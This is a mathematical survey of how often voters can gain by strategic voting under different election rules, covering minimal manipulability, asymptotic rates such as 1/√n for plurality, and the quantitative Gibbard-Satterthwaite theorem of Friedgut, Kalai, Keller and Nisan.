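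Over electorates of 3 to 20 voters, instant-runoff voting and Nanson's rule most often had the lowest index of the ten rules, but which was lower usually depended on how ties were treated and the exact number of voters. The indices rise and fall in a pattern that repeats every two voters for Nanson's rule and every six for instant-runoff voting. With three alternatives, instant-runoff voting was the least manipulable rule under every treatment of ties at 8, 14 and 20 voters, and Nanson's rule was at 16 voters. With four alternatives, Nanson's rule often alternated as the least manipulable rule with a variant that removes only the lowest Borda scorer each time, but their indices differed only in the fourth decimal place, which is too little to be a practical reason to choose one over the other.

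Pritchard and Wilson (2009), in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, prove that under impartial culture the probability of any tie in the scores approaches zero as the electorate grows, for rules that award points by position, such as plurality and Borda. The treatment of ties therefore changes the index by fewer percentage points in larger electorates. It can still affect which rule ranks best, because a single voter can change the result only when the scores are nearly level, and those profiles become rare too.

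### Other measures give other rankings

Aleskerov and colleagues also calculated the share of false ballots that help the voter who casts them, averaged over all voters and profiles. This is the average manipulation power, except that the random ballot is never the true one. For Nanson's rule with four voters, three alternatives and ties left unresolved, a random false ballot improves the result for the voter in 2.5 per cent of cases, makes no difference in 33.9 per cent and makes it worse in 63.6 per cent. For 14 to 20 voters, Nanson's rule had the lowest share of helpful false ballots among the ten rules.

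The Borda rule has one of the higher Nitzan-Kelly indices in the table, but it does best on a measure that Berker, Conitzer and colleagues introduced in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (2026). The measure is the number of extra copies of a voter's honest ballot needed, in the worst case, to guarantee a result at least as good as the voter's best lie would produce. This number is n − 1 for instant-runoff voting and (n − 1)/2, rounded up, for plurality. For Borda it is m − 2 however many people vote, so with three alternatives one extra honest ballot is enough. Berker and colleagues prove that no anonymous, onto rule can guarantee a lower number for electorates of every size. The measure requires no assumption about how likely each profile is, but it does not show how often a profitable lie exists.

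### The least manipulable rules

The Nitzan-Kelly index also has a weakness, since the rules with the lowest values are terrible. The near-dictatorial rule, which elects one voter's favourite at every profile except one, can be defined for any number of alternatives. The would-be dictator can manipulate only at the exceptional profile. With n voters and m alternatives, each of the other n − 1 voters can manipulate at m!/2 − 1 profiles (two when m = 3). Half of the m! rankings put the exceptional winner above the would-be dictator's favourite, and one of these is excluded because it is the voter's ballot at the exceptional profile. The total is (n − 1)(m!/2 − 1) + 1. With ten voters and four alternatives, that is 100 profiles out of 63 trillion.

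*Minimal Manipulability of Social Choice Functions*, by Maus, Peters and Storcken, reports that Fristrup and Keiding proved in 1998 that with two voters and at least four alternatives, every onto rule without a dictator has at least this many manipulable profiles. Maus and colleagues proved the same for three or more voters and any m ≥ 3, provided that the rule respects unanimity. They also showed that in this case only the near-dictatorial rules reach the minimum.

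With three alternatives, the count can be even lower if the rule need not satisfy unanimity. Suppose a wins if every voter has the ranking abc. Otherwise, b wins if every voter prefers b to c, and c wins if not. A voter can gain by lying only if they have the ranking acb and all the others have abc. The honest result is then c, but reporting abc elects a. That makes n manipulable profiles, one for each voter. For three voters, Kelly knew of no rule with fewer than five manipulable profiles, but Maus and colleagues proved that the minimum is three. The rule is anonymous, so a low count does not require favouring one voter. But it violates unanimity, because it elects c when every voter has the ranking acb.

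The table gives the minimum for three alternatives and at least three voters (four for the last row). With ten voters there are about 60 million profiles.

| Onto rules without a dictator | Fewest manipulable profiles | With ten voters |
|---|---|---|
| No further requirement | n | 10 |
| Anonymous | n | 10 |
| Respecting unanimity | 2n − 1 | 19 |
| Anonymous and respecting unanimity | 2ⁿ − 2 | 1,022 |
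| Anonymous and using only first choices | n × 2ⁿ | 10,240 |

One rule that reaches 2ⁿ − 2 keeps c, the status quo, unless every voter prefers a to c or every voter prefers b to c. If only one of a and b has this unanimous support, it wins. If both do, a wins unless every voter prefers b to a. The rule is manipulable only when all voters rank c last but disagree about a and b. A voter with the ranking bac can then report bca, so that a no longer has unanimous support over c and b wins.

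The last row is for a stricter rule, which elects the status quo unless every voter ranks the same other alternative first. Maus, Peters and Storcken prove in *Anonymous Voting and Minimal Manipulability* that this rule is the least manipulable of its kind for any number of alternatives, as long as there are more voters than alternatives. With four voters and three alternatives, it is manipulable at 64 profiles, compared with 240 for plurality. Maus and colleagues note that the Council of the European Union sometimes decides this way, but they consider the rule too rigid for most elections and offer the minimum as a benchmark.

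### The limits of counting

Under an anonymous rule, only the number of voters with each ranking matters, so complete enumeration doesn't require checking every profile. A computer can check one profile for each combination of numbers and multiply the result by the number of profiles that share it. With 15 voters and three alternatives, this reduces 470 billion profiles to 15,504 cases. Veselova used this method for every electorate from 3 to 15 voters. Ivanov's *On Efficient Schemes of Estimating the Degree of Manipulability of Aggregation Procedures* reports calculations for 27 rules with up to 100 voters and five alternatives. But the reduction shrinks quickly as alternatives are added. With ten voters and five alternatives, more than 200 trillion combinations remain.

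Exact figures for a few small electorates are also a poor guide to large ones. With alphabetical tie-breaking and three alternatives, Borda's index falls from 38.9 per cent with two voters to 23.6 per cent with three, then rises to 31.0 per cent with four. Plurality's index rises from 11.1 per cent with two voters to 16.7 with three, 18.5 with four and 23.1 with five. It must eventually fall, because one ballot can change a plurality result only when the leading alternatives are within a vote or two of each other, and such close results become rare as the electorate grows.

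## How often one voter can manipulate familiar rules in a large electorate

The economist Prasanta Pattanaik conjectured in 1975 that "the possibility of strategic voting by single individuals" would shrink as the number of individuals grew (quoted in Dey and Narahari, 2013, *Asymptotic collusion-proofness of voting rules*). Under impartial culture, the conjecture holds for nearly all the rules people use.

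Pazner and Wesley gave the first proof, for the plurality rule. According to the history in Xia (2022), *The Impact of a Coalition*, they showed that the probability of a profile that one voter can manipulate tends to zero as the electorate grows. They circulated the result in 1974 as a working paper, *A Limit Theorem on the Cheatproofness of the Plurality Rule*, and published it in 1978 as *Cheatproofness Properties of the Plurality Rule in Large Societies*.

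A voting rule is asymptotically strategy-proof if the share of manipulable profiles approaches zero as the number of voters n increases, with the number of alternatives m held fixed. Because a single voting rule takes a fixed number of ballots, this is a property of a family of rules, one for each size of electorate.

Peleg (1979), in *A note on manipulability of large voting schemes*, defined this notion as "asymptotic nonmanipulability" and proved that a much wider class of rules has it. The class includes all scoring rules (those that award points by position on the ballot), such as plurality, Borda and antiplurality. Xia notes that Peleg's theorem holds not only under impartial culture but whenever voters draw their rankings independently from the same distribution and every ranking has some chance.

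How fast the share tends to zero matters, because a share that falls slowly could still be large in every electorate that will ever exist. A short calculation gives the rate for plurality with three alternatives.

### One ballot in a plurality election

Consider a's lead over b, the number of first places for a minus the number for b. Under impartial culture, each voter changes this lead by +1, −1 or 0, with probability 1/3 each. The average change is zero and its variance is (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3, so with n independent voters the lead has variance 2n/3. In a large electorate the lead approximately follows a normal distribution, and the probability that it takes any one particular value close to zero is about

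1/√(2π × 2n/3) = √(3/(4πn)) ≈ 0.489/√n.

Suppose a and b are close together, c is well behind, and ties go to the alphabetically first alternative. Then one voter can manipulate the result only if a and b tie or b is one vote ahead. Voters who put a or b first cannot gain, because their favourite either wins already or already has their vote, so only c's supporters can manipulate. If a and b tie, a wins, and a voter with the ranking cba can elect b by putting b first. If b is one vote ahead, a voter with the ranking cab can put a first and create a tie, which a wins. If a is one vote ahead, a switch from c to b creates a tie that a still wins. One voter cannot overturn a larger lead. About a sixth of the voters hold each ranking, so a large electorate almost certainly includes someone with the ranking needed.

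When a and b are nearly level, c is about equally likely to be ahead of them or behind them, which gives a factor of 1/2. There are three pairs that could be in the lead, and two suitable margins for each pair. The share of manipulable profiles is therefore about

3 × 2 × 1/2 × √(3/(4πn)) ≈ 1.47/√n.

(Profiles where all three alternatives are nearly level need separate treatment, but their share is of order 1/n, which is too small to affect the result.)

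The formula gives 4.6 per cent for 1,000 voters, 1.5 per cent for 10,000 and 0.15 per cent for a million (about one profile in 680). Quadrupling the number of voters halves the share. If ties stay unresolved, c's supporters can also gain when a is one vote ahead, so three margins count instead of two and the constant rises to 2.2. The formula is very inaccurate for tiny electorates. With five voters it gives 66 per cent, but the exact figure is 23.1 per cent.

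Close results are normal under impartial culture. Pritchard and Slinko, in *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*, derive the average gap between the winner and the runner-up under any scoring rule. For plurality with three alternatives, it is about 0.49√n votes, which is 49 votes in an electorate of 10,000 and about 490 votes, or 0.05 per cent, in an electorate of a million.

The share measures how often at least one voter can manipulate. A given voter can do so only a sixth as often, about 0.24/√n of the time, because that voter must also hold the useful ranking. A voter's manipulation power is a third of that frequency, as in the three-voter election. With a million voters, it is about one in 12,000.

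The powers of all million voters, however, add up to about 81. This sum grows as √n, even though the share of manipulable profiles shrinks as 1/√n, because many voters can manipulate at the same profile. When the two leaders are tied, roughly n/6 voters could each change the result alone.

### Bounds for plurality and other rules

*On asymptotic strategy-proofness of the plurality and the run-off rules* (Slinko 2002) proves that this rate is correct up to a constant factor for plurality with any number of alternatives. In a large electorate, the share of manipulable profiles is between k/√n and K/√n, where k and K are constants that do not depend on n. The paper also proves an upper bound of the same form for the two-round runoff.

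Other rules have similar upper bounds. Fristrup and Keiding (1989), in *Asymptotical Strategy-Proofness of Scoring Methods*, had already found the 1/√n rate for scoring rules, even counting every profile without a clear winner as a failure. In *On Asymptotic Strategy-Proofness of Classical Social Choice Rules* (2000), Slinko obtained the same rate for "all classical social choice rules", including rules based on head-to-head majorities. *The Majoritarian Compromise is Asymptotically Strategy-Proof* (1999) gave a similar bound for the majoritarian compromise, which chooses an alternative that a majority ranks first or, if there is none, one that a majority ranks first or second, and so on down the ballot.

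A short proof in Slinko's *How Large a Coalitional Should Be to Manipulate an Election?* shows where the square root comes from. It covers scoring rules that give each place on the ballot more points than the place below it, as Borda does.

Let a and b be two alternatives. If we delete a from every ballot, there are ((m − 1)!)ⁿ possible profiles of the other alternatives, and for each there are mⁿ ways to put a back. If one way places a at least as high as another does on every ballot, and higher on at least one, then a's score is higher and b's is no higher, so a's lead over b is larger. Therefore, if two ways of putting a back produce the same lead, neither can be obtained from the other just by raising a.

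The number of arrangements that can all be unrelated in this sense is limited. In the simplest case, the arrangements are sets of voters, and two sets are unrelated if neither contains the other. When n is even, the largest collection of unrelated sets consists of every set containing exactly half the voters. For large n, this is about 0.8/√n of the 2ⁿ possible sets. Ian Anderson proved a more general result in 1969, which implies that at most a constant times mⁿ/√n of the ways to put candidate a back can produce any one value of the lead.

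The same fraction applies whichever profile of the other alternatives remained, so a's lead over b takes any given value in at most a constant times 1/√n of all profiles. One voter can change a score by only a limited number of points, so only a fixed number of leads can matter for each pair. The number of pairs is also fixed, so adding up the fractions still gives a constant times 1/√n. The proof needs no normal approximation and works for an electorate of any size.

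Lower bounds for rules other than plurality took much longer to prove. Xia proved them for all scoring rules with whole-number points, for instant-runoff voting and for several rules that elect the Condorcet winner when there is one. The last group includes Copeland's rule, which elects the alternative with the best record in head-to-head contests, and maximin, which elects the one whose worst head-to-head result is least bad. For any fixed number of alternatives, all of these rules have a manipulable share of order 1/√n, so they can differ by a constant factor but not in how fast the share shrinks as the electorate grows.

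The constants differ from rule to rule. Under Borda with three alternatives, the lead of one alternative over another has variance 2n, three times as much as under plurality, so any given narrow lead is less likely by a factor of √3. A voter who wants to overturn that lead can still change it by only one point, because the honest ballot already gives the preferred alternative more points than its rival. The manipulable share is therefore about 0.85/√n.

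With three alternatives, the two-round runoff and instant-runoff voting choose the same winner. Under either rule, a false ballot can help only by changing who reaches the final, because a voter who prefers the losing finalist already ranks it above the winner on an honest ballot. Changing who reaches the final requires a near-tie for second place. In about 63 per cent of those near-ties, the alternative with the most first places would beat either rival, so changing which rival advances would not change the winner. Working through the other cases gives a probability of manipulation of about 0.75/√n.

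The table gives the percentage of manipulable profiles with three alternatives and alphabetical tie-breaking. The figures for four voters are exact, and the rest are approximations from these formulas.

| Rule | 4 voters | 1,000 voters | 10,000 voters | 1,000,000 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 18.5 | 4.6 | 1.5 | 0.15 |
| Borda | 31.0 | 2.7 | 0.85 | 0.085 |
| Instant-runoff | 9.3 | 2.4 | 0.75 | 0.075 |

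Borda is much easier to manipulate than plurality in a committee of four, but harder in a town of 10,000. Pritchard and Slinko mention a similar earlier finding by the mathematician Donald Saari. In his geometric model, Borda was the scoring rule least open to small-scale manipulation with three alternatives, though not with four.

### Small groups and voters who resemble their neighbours

These results mostly concern voters who act alone and form their preferences independently. Baharad and Neeman (2002), in *The asymptotic strategyproofness of scoring and Condorcet consistent rules*, relaxed both conditions for scoring rules. They allowed a group of fixed size g to coordinate its ballots. If the top and bottom places on a ballot differ by s points, the group can change the lead of one alternative over another by at most gs in the relevant direction, so it can reverse only leads between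 0 and gs. In a large electorate the probability of such a lead is at most about

gs/(σ√(2πn)),

where σ² measures how much each additional voter adds to the variance of the lead. Ten voters acting together have ten times the bound of one voter, but the bound still tends to zero. (A group that grows with the electorate need not become powerless.)

They also allowed some dependence between voters. Each voter, considered alone, is still equally likely to hold any ranking, but the preferences of voters who are close together in some order, such as neighbours along a street, may be correlated. The correlations must shrink fast enough with distance that their sum is finite. In one of their examples, the correlation is 1/2 between neighbours, 1/4 between voters two places apart, 1/8 at three places, and so on.

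Correlation of this kind between voters makes an election harder to manipulate. If each voter's contribution to the lead followed that pattern, σ² would be 1 + 2(1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 3 times its value for independent voters. Leads would be larger, and the bound on the probability of a near-tie would fall by a factor of √3.

The rate is less firmly established for dependent voters than for independent ones. Baharad and Neeman use a central limit theorem for dependent variables, which shows that the lead divided by √n approaches a normal distribution. This proves that near-ties become rare. But Xia points out that the error in such approximations can be of order 1/√n, as large as the probability being estimated. Getting the exact rate requires assuming that the normal curve remains accurate across a range of only a few points. Slinko's counting argument avoids this difficulty for independent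 voters.

Baharad and Neeman conclude that if working out a false ballot took even a little effort, that would protect scoring rules from manipulation in large groups. Their result assumes that every ranking is equally likely for every voter, which limits how widely it applies. Slinko notes that under another common model, impartial anonymous culture, the probability that one voter can manipulate falls faster, at a rate of 1/n.

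### Rules that stay manipulable

A rule is Condorcet-consistent if it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. Baharad and Neeman show that, among profiles with a Condorcet winner, the share that a small group can manipulate falls at the familiar 1/√n rate, because the group has to overturn one of the winner's head-to-head victories and very few are close enough. But Guilbaud found that with three alternatives, about 8.77 per cent of profiles in a large electorate have no Condorcet winner. The long-run share of all profiles that can be manipulated therefore depends on whom the rule elects in these cases.

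Copeland's rule and the top-cycle rule, which picks at random from the smallest group of alternatives that beat everything outside it, depend only on which alternative wins each head-to-head contest. One voter can therefore affect either rule only if a single ballot can change the result of some contest. With three alternatives and an odd number n of voters, at least one of the three contests has a margin of one vote in at most about 4.8/√n of profiles. This bound approaches zero as n grows, so both rules are asymptotically strategy-proof.

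Baharad and Neeman construct a Condorcet-consistent rule that is not asymptotically strategyproof, using three alternatives and an odd number of voters. If no Condorcet winner exists, the rule counts the voters who rank alternative a first and elects a if the number is even and b if it is odd.

If there is a cycle and the number of ballots ranking a first is even, a wins. Anyone who prefers b to a has ranked b or c first, and can elect b by moving a to the top of their ballot, which makes the number odd. If the number is odd and b wins, a voter who ranks a first can elect a by putting another candidate first. The cycle must survive the change of one ballot, and in a large electorate the majorities are nearly always big enough for that. The manipulable share therefore approaches 8.8 per cent as the electorate grows. With about a million voters, it is about sixty times the share for plurality.

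A voter who wants to stop candidate a from winning has to rank it first, which is reason enough to reject the odd-or-even rule. The rule still proves that a large electorate does not by itself make a single ballot unimportant, because one ballot can change the result in every profile with a cycle, however many people vote. Under plurality, one ballot cannot change the winner in most profiles, because the nearest profile with a different winner is many ballots away.

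Xia's upper bound identifies a broad class of rules that behave like plurality. Write N with a ranking for the number of voters who hold it. With three alternatives, a's lead over b under Borda is

N(abc) + 2N(acb) − N(bac) − 2N(bca) + N(cab) − N(cba).

The Borda winner depends only on whether this sum and the corresponding sums for the other two pairs are positive, negative or zero. Instant-runoff voting with three alternatives needs six such sums, three to compare first places and three for the possible finals. A generalised scoring rule is any rule that picks the winner from the signs of a fixed number of weighted sums of this kind, and all the familiar rules are generalised scoring rules. Xia proves that, for a fixed number of alternatives, the fraction of profiles at which one voter can manipulate any such rule is at most a constant times 1/√n. A single ballot can change a sign only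 when the sum is already close to zero. The rule with the 8.8 per cent limit depends on whether a number is odd or even, which is not determined by the signs of such sums, so it is not a generalised scoring rule.

The number of alternatives has to stay fixed, and Xia warns that the constants may grow exponentially with it. Dey and Narahari instead fixed the number of voters and let the number of alternatives grow. They asked whether an additional voter could ever gain by lying. Under Borda and antiplurality, the share of profiles that are safe from such a voter does not approach 100 per cent. Under plurality it does, but only if ties go the newcomer's way. With far more alternatives than voters, the first choices almost always all differ, so no alternative has more than one vote. A newcomer whose favourite has none can then give it one vote and win the tie. If ties go against the newcomer,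 that honest vote is wasted, and the newcomer does better by giving a second vote to an alternative that already has one.

Most mathematically possible rules do not become harder to manipulate as the electorate grows. For random rules like those that Kelly sampled, with three alternatives, the probability that none of n voters can gain by lying is (92/243)ⁿ. With ten voters, such a rule is therefore manipulable, on average, at more than 99.99 per cent of profiles. The share of manipulable profiles can also shrink much faster than 1/√n. One rule keeps the status quo unless every voter ranks the same other alternative first. With three alternatives, the share for this rule is only n/3ⁿ, because it elects the status quo almost every time.

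## A lower bound for every rule with three alternatives

The rule that requires unanimity to change the status quo is manipulable at very few profiles, but only because the status quo almost always wins. Another rule might be as responsive to voters as plurality is and still give them almost no chance to gain by lying. Calculations for familiar rules cannot exclude this, because there are 3 to the power 6ⁿ possible rules for three alternatives and n voters.

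In *Elections Can be Manipulated Often* (2008), Friedgut, Kalai and Nisan proved that the share of manipulable profiles cannot be exponentially small if the rule has three alternatives, is neutral and is not close to a dictatorship. In 2011, with Nathan Keller, they removed the neutrality requirement.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem concerns the sum of all the voters' manipulation powers, written T below.

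> Suppose a voting rule for three alternatives is at distance at least ε from every dictatorship and from every rule with at most two possible winners. Then T ≥ Cε⁶, where C is a positive constant that does not depend on the rule or the number of voters. If the rule is also neutral, T ≥ C′ε² for another such constant C′.

With three alternatives, a rule's distance from having only two winners is the probability that the least successful alternative wins. For plurality in a large electorate, this is about 1/3. The distance from a dictatorship is about 2/3, because one voter's favourite is hardly more likely to win than any other alternative. So ε is about 1/3, and the theorem's lower bound on T does not shrink as the electorate grows. A neutral rule elects each alternative equally often, which is why the 2008 theorem needed a condition only on the distance from dictatorships.

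Without ε the statement would be false. The rule that protects the status quo elects each of the other two alternatives with probability 3⁻ⁿ, so it is within 3⁻ⁿ of a rule with two possible winners, and its T is only n/3ⁿ⁺¹. Near-dictatorial rules can also have a very small T, so the bound must account for the distance from dictatorship too.

Since T is at most n times the share of manipulable profiles, that share must be at least Cε⁶/n. At least one voter must also have a power of Cε⁶/n or more. Both lower bounds shrink only in proportion to 1/n as the electorate grows.

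The theorem assumes impartial culture. Friedgut and colleagues called this unrealistic in 2008 but natural for a lower bound, because a weaker bound can still hold under other distributions. If every profile keeps at least a fraction δ of its impartial-culture probability, the new bound is at least δ times the original. But with many voters, δ can be tiny even when each voter's probabilities change only slightly. If each of 1,000 independent voters is one per cent less likely than under impartial culture to hold a particular ranking, the profile in which they all hold it keeps only 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ of its probability, or about one part in 23,000.

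### Moving the third alternative

The proof first measures how much the choice between a and b depends on where voters put c. It starts with a profile, keeps every voter's order of a and b, and redraws the position of c on every ballot. Each voter can put c above both, between them or below both, so n voters can place c in 3ⁿ ways for each pattern of preferences between a and b. Let D(a,b) be the probability that a wins at the original profile and b wins after the redraw.

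Plurality with three voters and alphabetical tie-breaking illustrates D(a,b). If two or three voters prefer a to b, b cannot win, and if none do, a cannot win. If exactly one voter prefers a to b, which happens with probability 3/8, either can win, depending on where the voters rank c. Of the 27 ways to place c in the three rankings, a wins in 8 and b wins in 12, so D(a,b) = 3/8 × 8/27 × 12/27 = 4/81.

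Friedgut and colleagues prove that D(a,b) ≤ 6T for every rule with three alternatives. In the example, T is 2/27, so 6T is 36/81, which is nine times D(a,b).

To see why, suppose that a wins at some profile, but another alternative, t, wins after one voter moves c down without changing the order of a and b. If the voter's original ranking puts t above a, then a voter who truly holds that ranking gains by moving c down. If it puts a above t, then the new ranking does too, because moving c down cannot lift another alternative above a. A voter who truly holds the new ranking then gains by moving c back up. The same argument applies when b is the original winner.

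We call each such move an exit. To calculate manipulation power, we draw a profile and a random replacement ballot. The replacement keeps the voter's order of a and b with probability 1/2, and when it does, it puts c in the required position with probability 1/3. T is therefore at least one sixth of the average number of exits per pattern, divided by 3ⁿ.

It remains to show that if the position of c matters often, there must be many exits. Suppose first that there are none. Then moving c down never takes a win away from a or b, so an inequality that T. E. Harris proved in 1960 applies. It states that if moving any of several independent choices in a given direction can only help two events, the events occur together at least as often as they would if they were independent. So if a won at 30 per cent of the placements and b at 20 per cent, both would have to win at 6 per cent or more. Since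 an election has one winner, either a or b must never win under that pattern, and D(a,b) is zero.

When there are some exits, let A be the set of placements at which a wins and B the set at which b wins. The proof goes through the voters one at a time and replaces placements in A with others where c is lower, until moving c down never leads out of the set. This keeps the number of placements the same, and every new placement accounts for at least one exit from the original set. The proof then changes B in the same way. By Harris's inequality, the changed sets share at least |A| × |B|/3ⁿ placements, where |A| and |B| are the sizes of the sets. The original sets shared none, so every shared placement is new to at least one of them and accounts for an exit. There are therefore at least |A| × |B|/3ⁿ exits. Dividing by 3ⁿ and averaging over all patterns turns this lower bound into D(a,b), and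 the bound of 6T follows.

This step works only when there is just one other alternative to move up and down. Friedgut and colleagues could not extend it to four alternatives, and *The Geometry of Manipulation* (Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel, 2009) used a different method for larger numbers.

### Building a pairwise ranking

If T is small, then whether a or b wins depends almost entirely on how voters order those two. This is close to Arrow's condition of independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the second step turns the voting rule into a method that satisfies the condition exactly. For each pattern of preferences between a and b, the method ranks higher whichever of the two wins at more of the 3ⁿ placements of c, and one fixed voter's preference breaks ties. The method ranks the other two pairs in the same way. Because it decides each pair separately, the three results may form a cycle.

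For three-voter plurality, this construction produces majority rule. When two voters prefer a to b, a wins at 20 of the 27 placements and b wins at none. When only one voter prefers a to b, b wins at 12 and a at 8. The other pairs also follow the majority.

The pairwise method sometimes conflicts with plurality, the rule it came from. At 24 of the 216 profiles, plurality elects a although the method ranks b above a, and at 24 it elects a although the method ranks c above a. Twelve profiles are in both groups, so the two conflict at 36 profiles, which are the same 36 at which a voter can manipulate.

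At any profile without a disagreement, the rule's winner beats both other alternatives in the pairwise method, so there is no cycle. Cycles are therefore at most as common as disagreements, which are rare if T is small. Under a given pattern, let p and q be the shares of placements at which a and b win. The method sides with the more frequent winner, so the probability of a disagreement is the smaller of p and q. D(a,b) is the average of p × q, which is at least the average of the smaller share squared, and an average of squares is never less than the square of the average. The probability of a disagreement over a and b is thus at most √D(a,b), or √(6T). Adding up the three pairs gives

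probability of a cycle ≤ 3√(6T).

The pairwise method is also at least as far from the trivial cases as the rule is, apart from a loss of at most 3√(6T). If the method almost always ranked a first, the rule would almost always elect a. If it almost always copied one voter's ranking, the rule would almost always elect that voter's favourite. If it almost always reversed one voter's ranking, the rule would almost always elect that voter's last choice. Such a rule is easy to manipulate, because four of the six possible ballots put a different alternative last and so get the voter a better result.

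### How rarely a neutral method can cycle

Arrow's theorem implies that a pairwise method on three alternatives can avoid cycles completely only if it copies or reverses one voter's ranking, or always puts the same alternative first or last. The last step needs a quantitative version of the theorem, which shows that a method that rarely produces cycles must be close to one of these methods.

Kalai (2002), in *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and arrow's theorem*, found a formula for the probability of a cycle that gives such a result for neutral methods. Write xᵢ = +1 if voter i prefers a to b and −1 otherwise. Let yᵢ record the voter's choice between b and c in the same way, and zᵢ the choice between c and a. A neutral method decides all three contests with the same function f, which takes the n votes in a contest and returns +1 or −1. A cycle occurs when f(x), f(y)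 and f(z) are equal. For any three numbers u, v and w that are each +1 or −1, the expression (1 + uv + vw + wu)/4 equals 1 if they are all the same and 0 if not. Averaging over all profiles gives

probability of a cycle = ¼ + ¾ × (average of f(x)f(y)).

For a single voter, xᵢ and yᵢ agree under only two of the six rankings, abc and cba. Their product is therefore +1 for two rankings and −1 for four, an average of −1/3.

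The Fourier part of the argument consists of writing f as a sum of products of votes. For majority rule with three voters,

f(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

Every function with values +1 and −1 has exactly one expansion of this kind, and the squares of its coefficients add up to 1. Let Wₖ be the sum of the squared coefficients on products of k votes. A product of k entries of x, multiplied by the same product from y, averages (−1/3)ᵏ, and different products average zero. In a neutral method, reversing every vote reverses the result, which leaves only products of an odd number of votes. So

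probability of a cycle = ¼(1 − W₁ − W₃/9 − W₅/81 − …).

Three-voter majority has W₁ = 3/4 and W₃ = 1/4, which gives a probability of 1/18. That is Guilbaud's 12 profiles out of 216.

The formula shows which neutral methods never cycle. The W's add up to 1, and every one after W₁ is divided by a number greater than 1, so the probability can be zero only if W₁ = 1. The function f is then a weighted sum of individual votes. If two voters had non-zero weights, the sum would take more than two values, so only one voter has a non-zero weight, and f either copies or reverses that voter's preference.

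It also shows that if W₁ falls short of 1 by η, the probability of a cycle is at least 2η/9. By a theorem that Friedgut, Kalai and Assaf Naor published in 2002, f must then agree with some voter, or with the reverse of some voter, on all possible votes except a fraction that is at most a fixed multiple of η. The probability of a cycle is therefore at least a constant times the method's distance from a dictatorship or its reverse.

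Majority rule in a large electorate is far from that extreme, since its W₁ approaches 2/π, or about 0.64. *Social choice, computational complexity, Gaussian geometry, and Boolean functions* (O'Donnell, 2014) derives the exact limit of the probability of a cycle from the central limit theorem. The lead of a over b and the lead of b over c, each divided by √n, approach normal variables with correlation −1/3. Sheppard's formula gives the probability that two such variables have opposite signs as the angle whose cosine is the correlation, divided by 180 degrees. Here the angle is 109.5 degrees and the probability is 0.608. The average of f(x)f(y) is then 0.392 − 0.608 = −0.216, and the probability of a cycle is ¼ − ¾ × 0.216, or about 0.088, which matches Guilbaud's 8.77 per cent.

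Reducing this figure with a method other than majority rule would require giving some voters more influence. In *Probabilistic View of Voting, Paradoxes, and Manipulation*, Mossel (2021) explains that majority rule has asymptotically the fewest cycles among methods in which each side of every contest is equally likely to win and no voter has much influence. This result follows from the Majority Is Stablest theorem.

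Kalai's bound completes the proof for neutral voting rules. If T is small, the pairwise method has a cycle with probability at most 3√(6T). By Kalai's bound, that probability is at least a constant times ε for a rule at distance ε from dictatorship. Combining the two inequalities and squaring gives T ≥ C′ε².

In a large electorate, the pairwise method built from plurality agrees with majority rule at nearly every profile, so it cycles with probability 0.0877. Then 3√(6T) ≥ 0.0877, which makes T at least 0.00014. The true value of T is about 81 with a million voters. The bound is far below the true value for plurality partly because the argument has to cover every rule at once.

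### Rules that are not neutral

Without neutrality, the three contests may use three different functions, and the expansions may include products of an even number of votes. A method can then produce very few cycles by almost always ranking the same alternative first. The 2008 paper left this case open.

In *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (2009), Mossel solved the corresponding problem for pairwise methods, starting from a short proof of Arrow's theorem by the economist Salvador Barberà. Suppose voter 1 can sometimes decide the contest between a and b, and voter 2 can sometimes decide the one between b and c. If the other votes in those two contests are fixed so that both voters are decisive, everybody's preference between c and a can be chosen so that every ballot remains a valid ranking, however voter 1 ranks a and b and however voter 2 ranks b and c. These choices fix the result between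 c and a, and the two voters can then vote so that the three results form a cycle.

Mossel's version gives a lower bound on how often this happens. If voter 1 is decisive in the first contest and voter 2 in the second, each with probability at least ε, then both are decisive at once with probability at least ε³. The two events depend on different but correlated votes, and an inequality by Christer Borell guarantees this bound. At least one of the 36 possible pairs of rankings for the two voters then produces a cycle, so the probability of a cycle is at least ε³/36.

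Mossel treats two other kinds of method separately. If no voter has much influence on more than one contest, a method behaves as if it reacted to normally distributed leads, and it must produce cycles unless some results are almost fixed in advance. If a single voter has a large influence on several contests, Mossel fixes that voter's ballot in each of the six possible ways and applies the previous case to what remains. He concludes that a pairwise method at distance ε from every method without cycles must have a cycle with probability at least exp(−c/ε²¹), for some constant c. This bound does not depend on the number of voters, but it shrinks very quickly as ε does.

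Keller (2010), in *A Tight Quantitative Version of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, improved the bound to a constant times ε³ and showed with an example that the exponent of 3 is the best possible, apart from logarithmic factors. In the example, one contest always has the same result, and each of the other two has the same result with probability 1 − ε. Friedgut and colleagues used Keller's bound in place of Kalai's, so 3√(6T) must be at least a constant times ε³. Squaring gives the ε⁶ in the theorem.

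The constant C is extremely small. Keller's argument works only for methods within about 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰³ of one that never cycles. For all others he relies on Mossel's bound, and substituting that distance for ε in exp(−c/ε²¹) gives exp(−c × 2¹⁰⁵⁰⁰⁰⁶³). (Friedgut and colleagues give a similar figure, but with the minus sign misplaced, which would make the constant almost exactly 1.) The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem already guarantees one manipulable profile, so T is at least 1/6ⁿ⁺¹. If c is about 1, the bound with C is stronger than this only when the number of voters has more than three million digits.

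A result that looks weaker is more useful for electorates that could exist. Mossel had also proved a bound for cycles that shrinks in proportion to ε³/n³ but has an ordinary constant. Using this instead of Keller's bound, Friedgut and colleagues find that T is at least a constant times ε⁶/n⁶. They put the constant at about 10⁻⁸, though following the steps of their proof gives a value closer to 2 × 10⁻¹³. A voter could never use a lower bound this small to decide whether manipulation was worth attempting. But the bound falls as a power of n, so it answers the question of 2008 without requiring an impossible number of voters. The problem does not arise for neutral rules, because Kalai's argument gives a reasonable constant.

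### How much power one voter must have

No lower bound on T can grow with the number of voters. Suppose a rule picks the plurality winner among three fixed voters and ignores everyone else. T is then 2/27 however many voters there are, and the rule's distances from a dictatorship and from having only two possible winners also stay the same.

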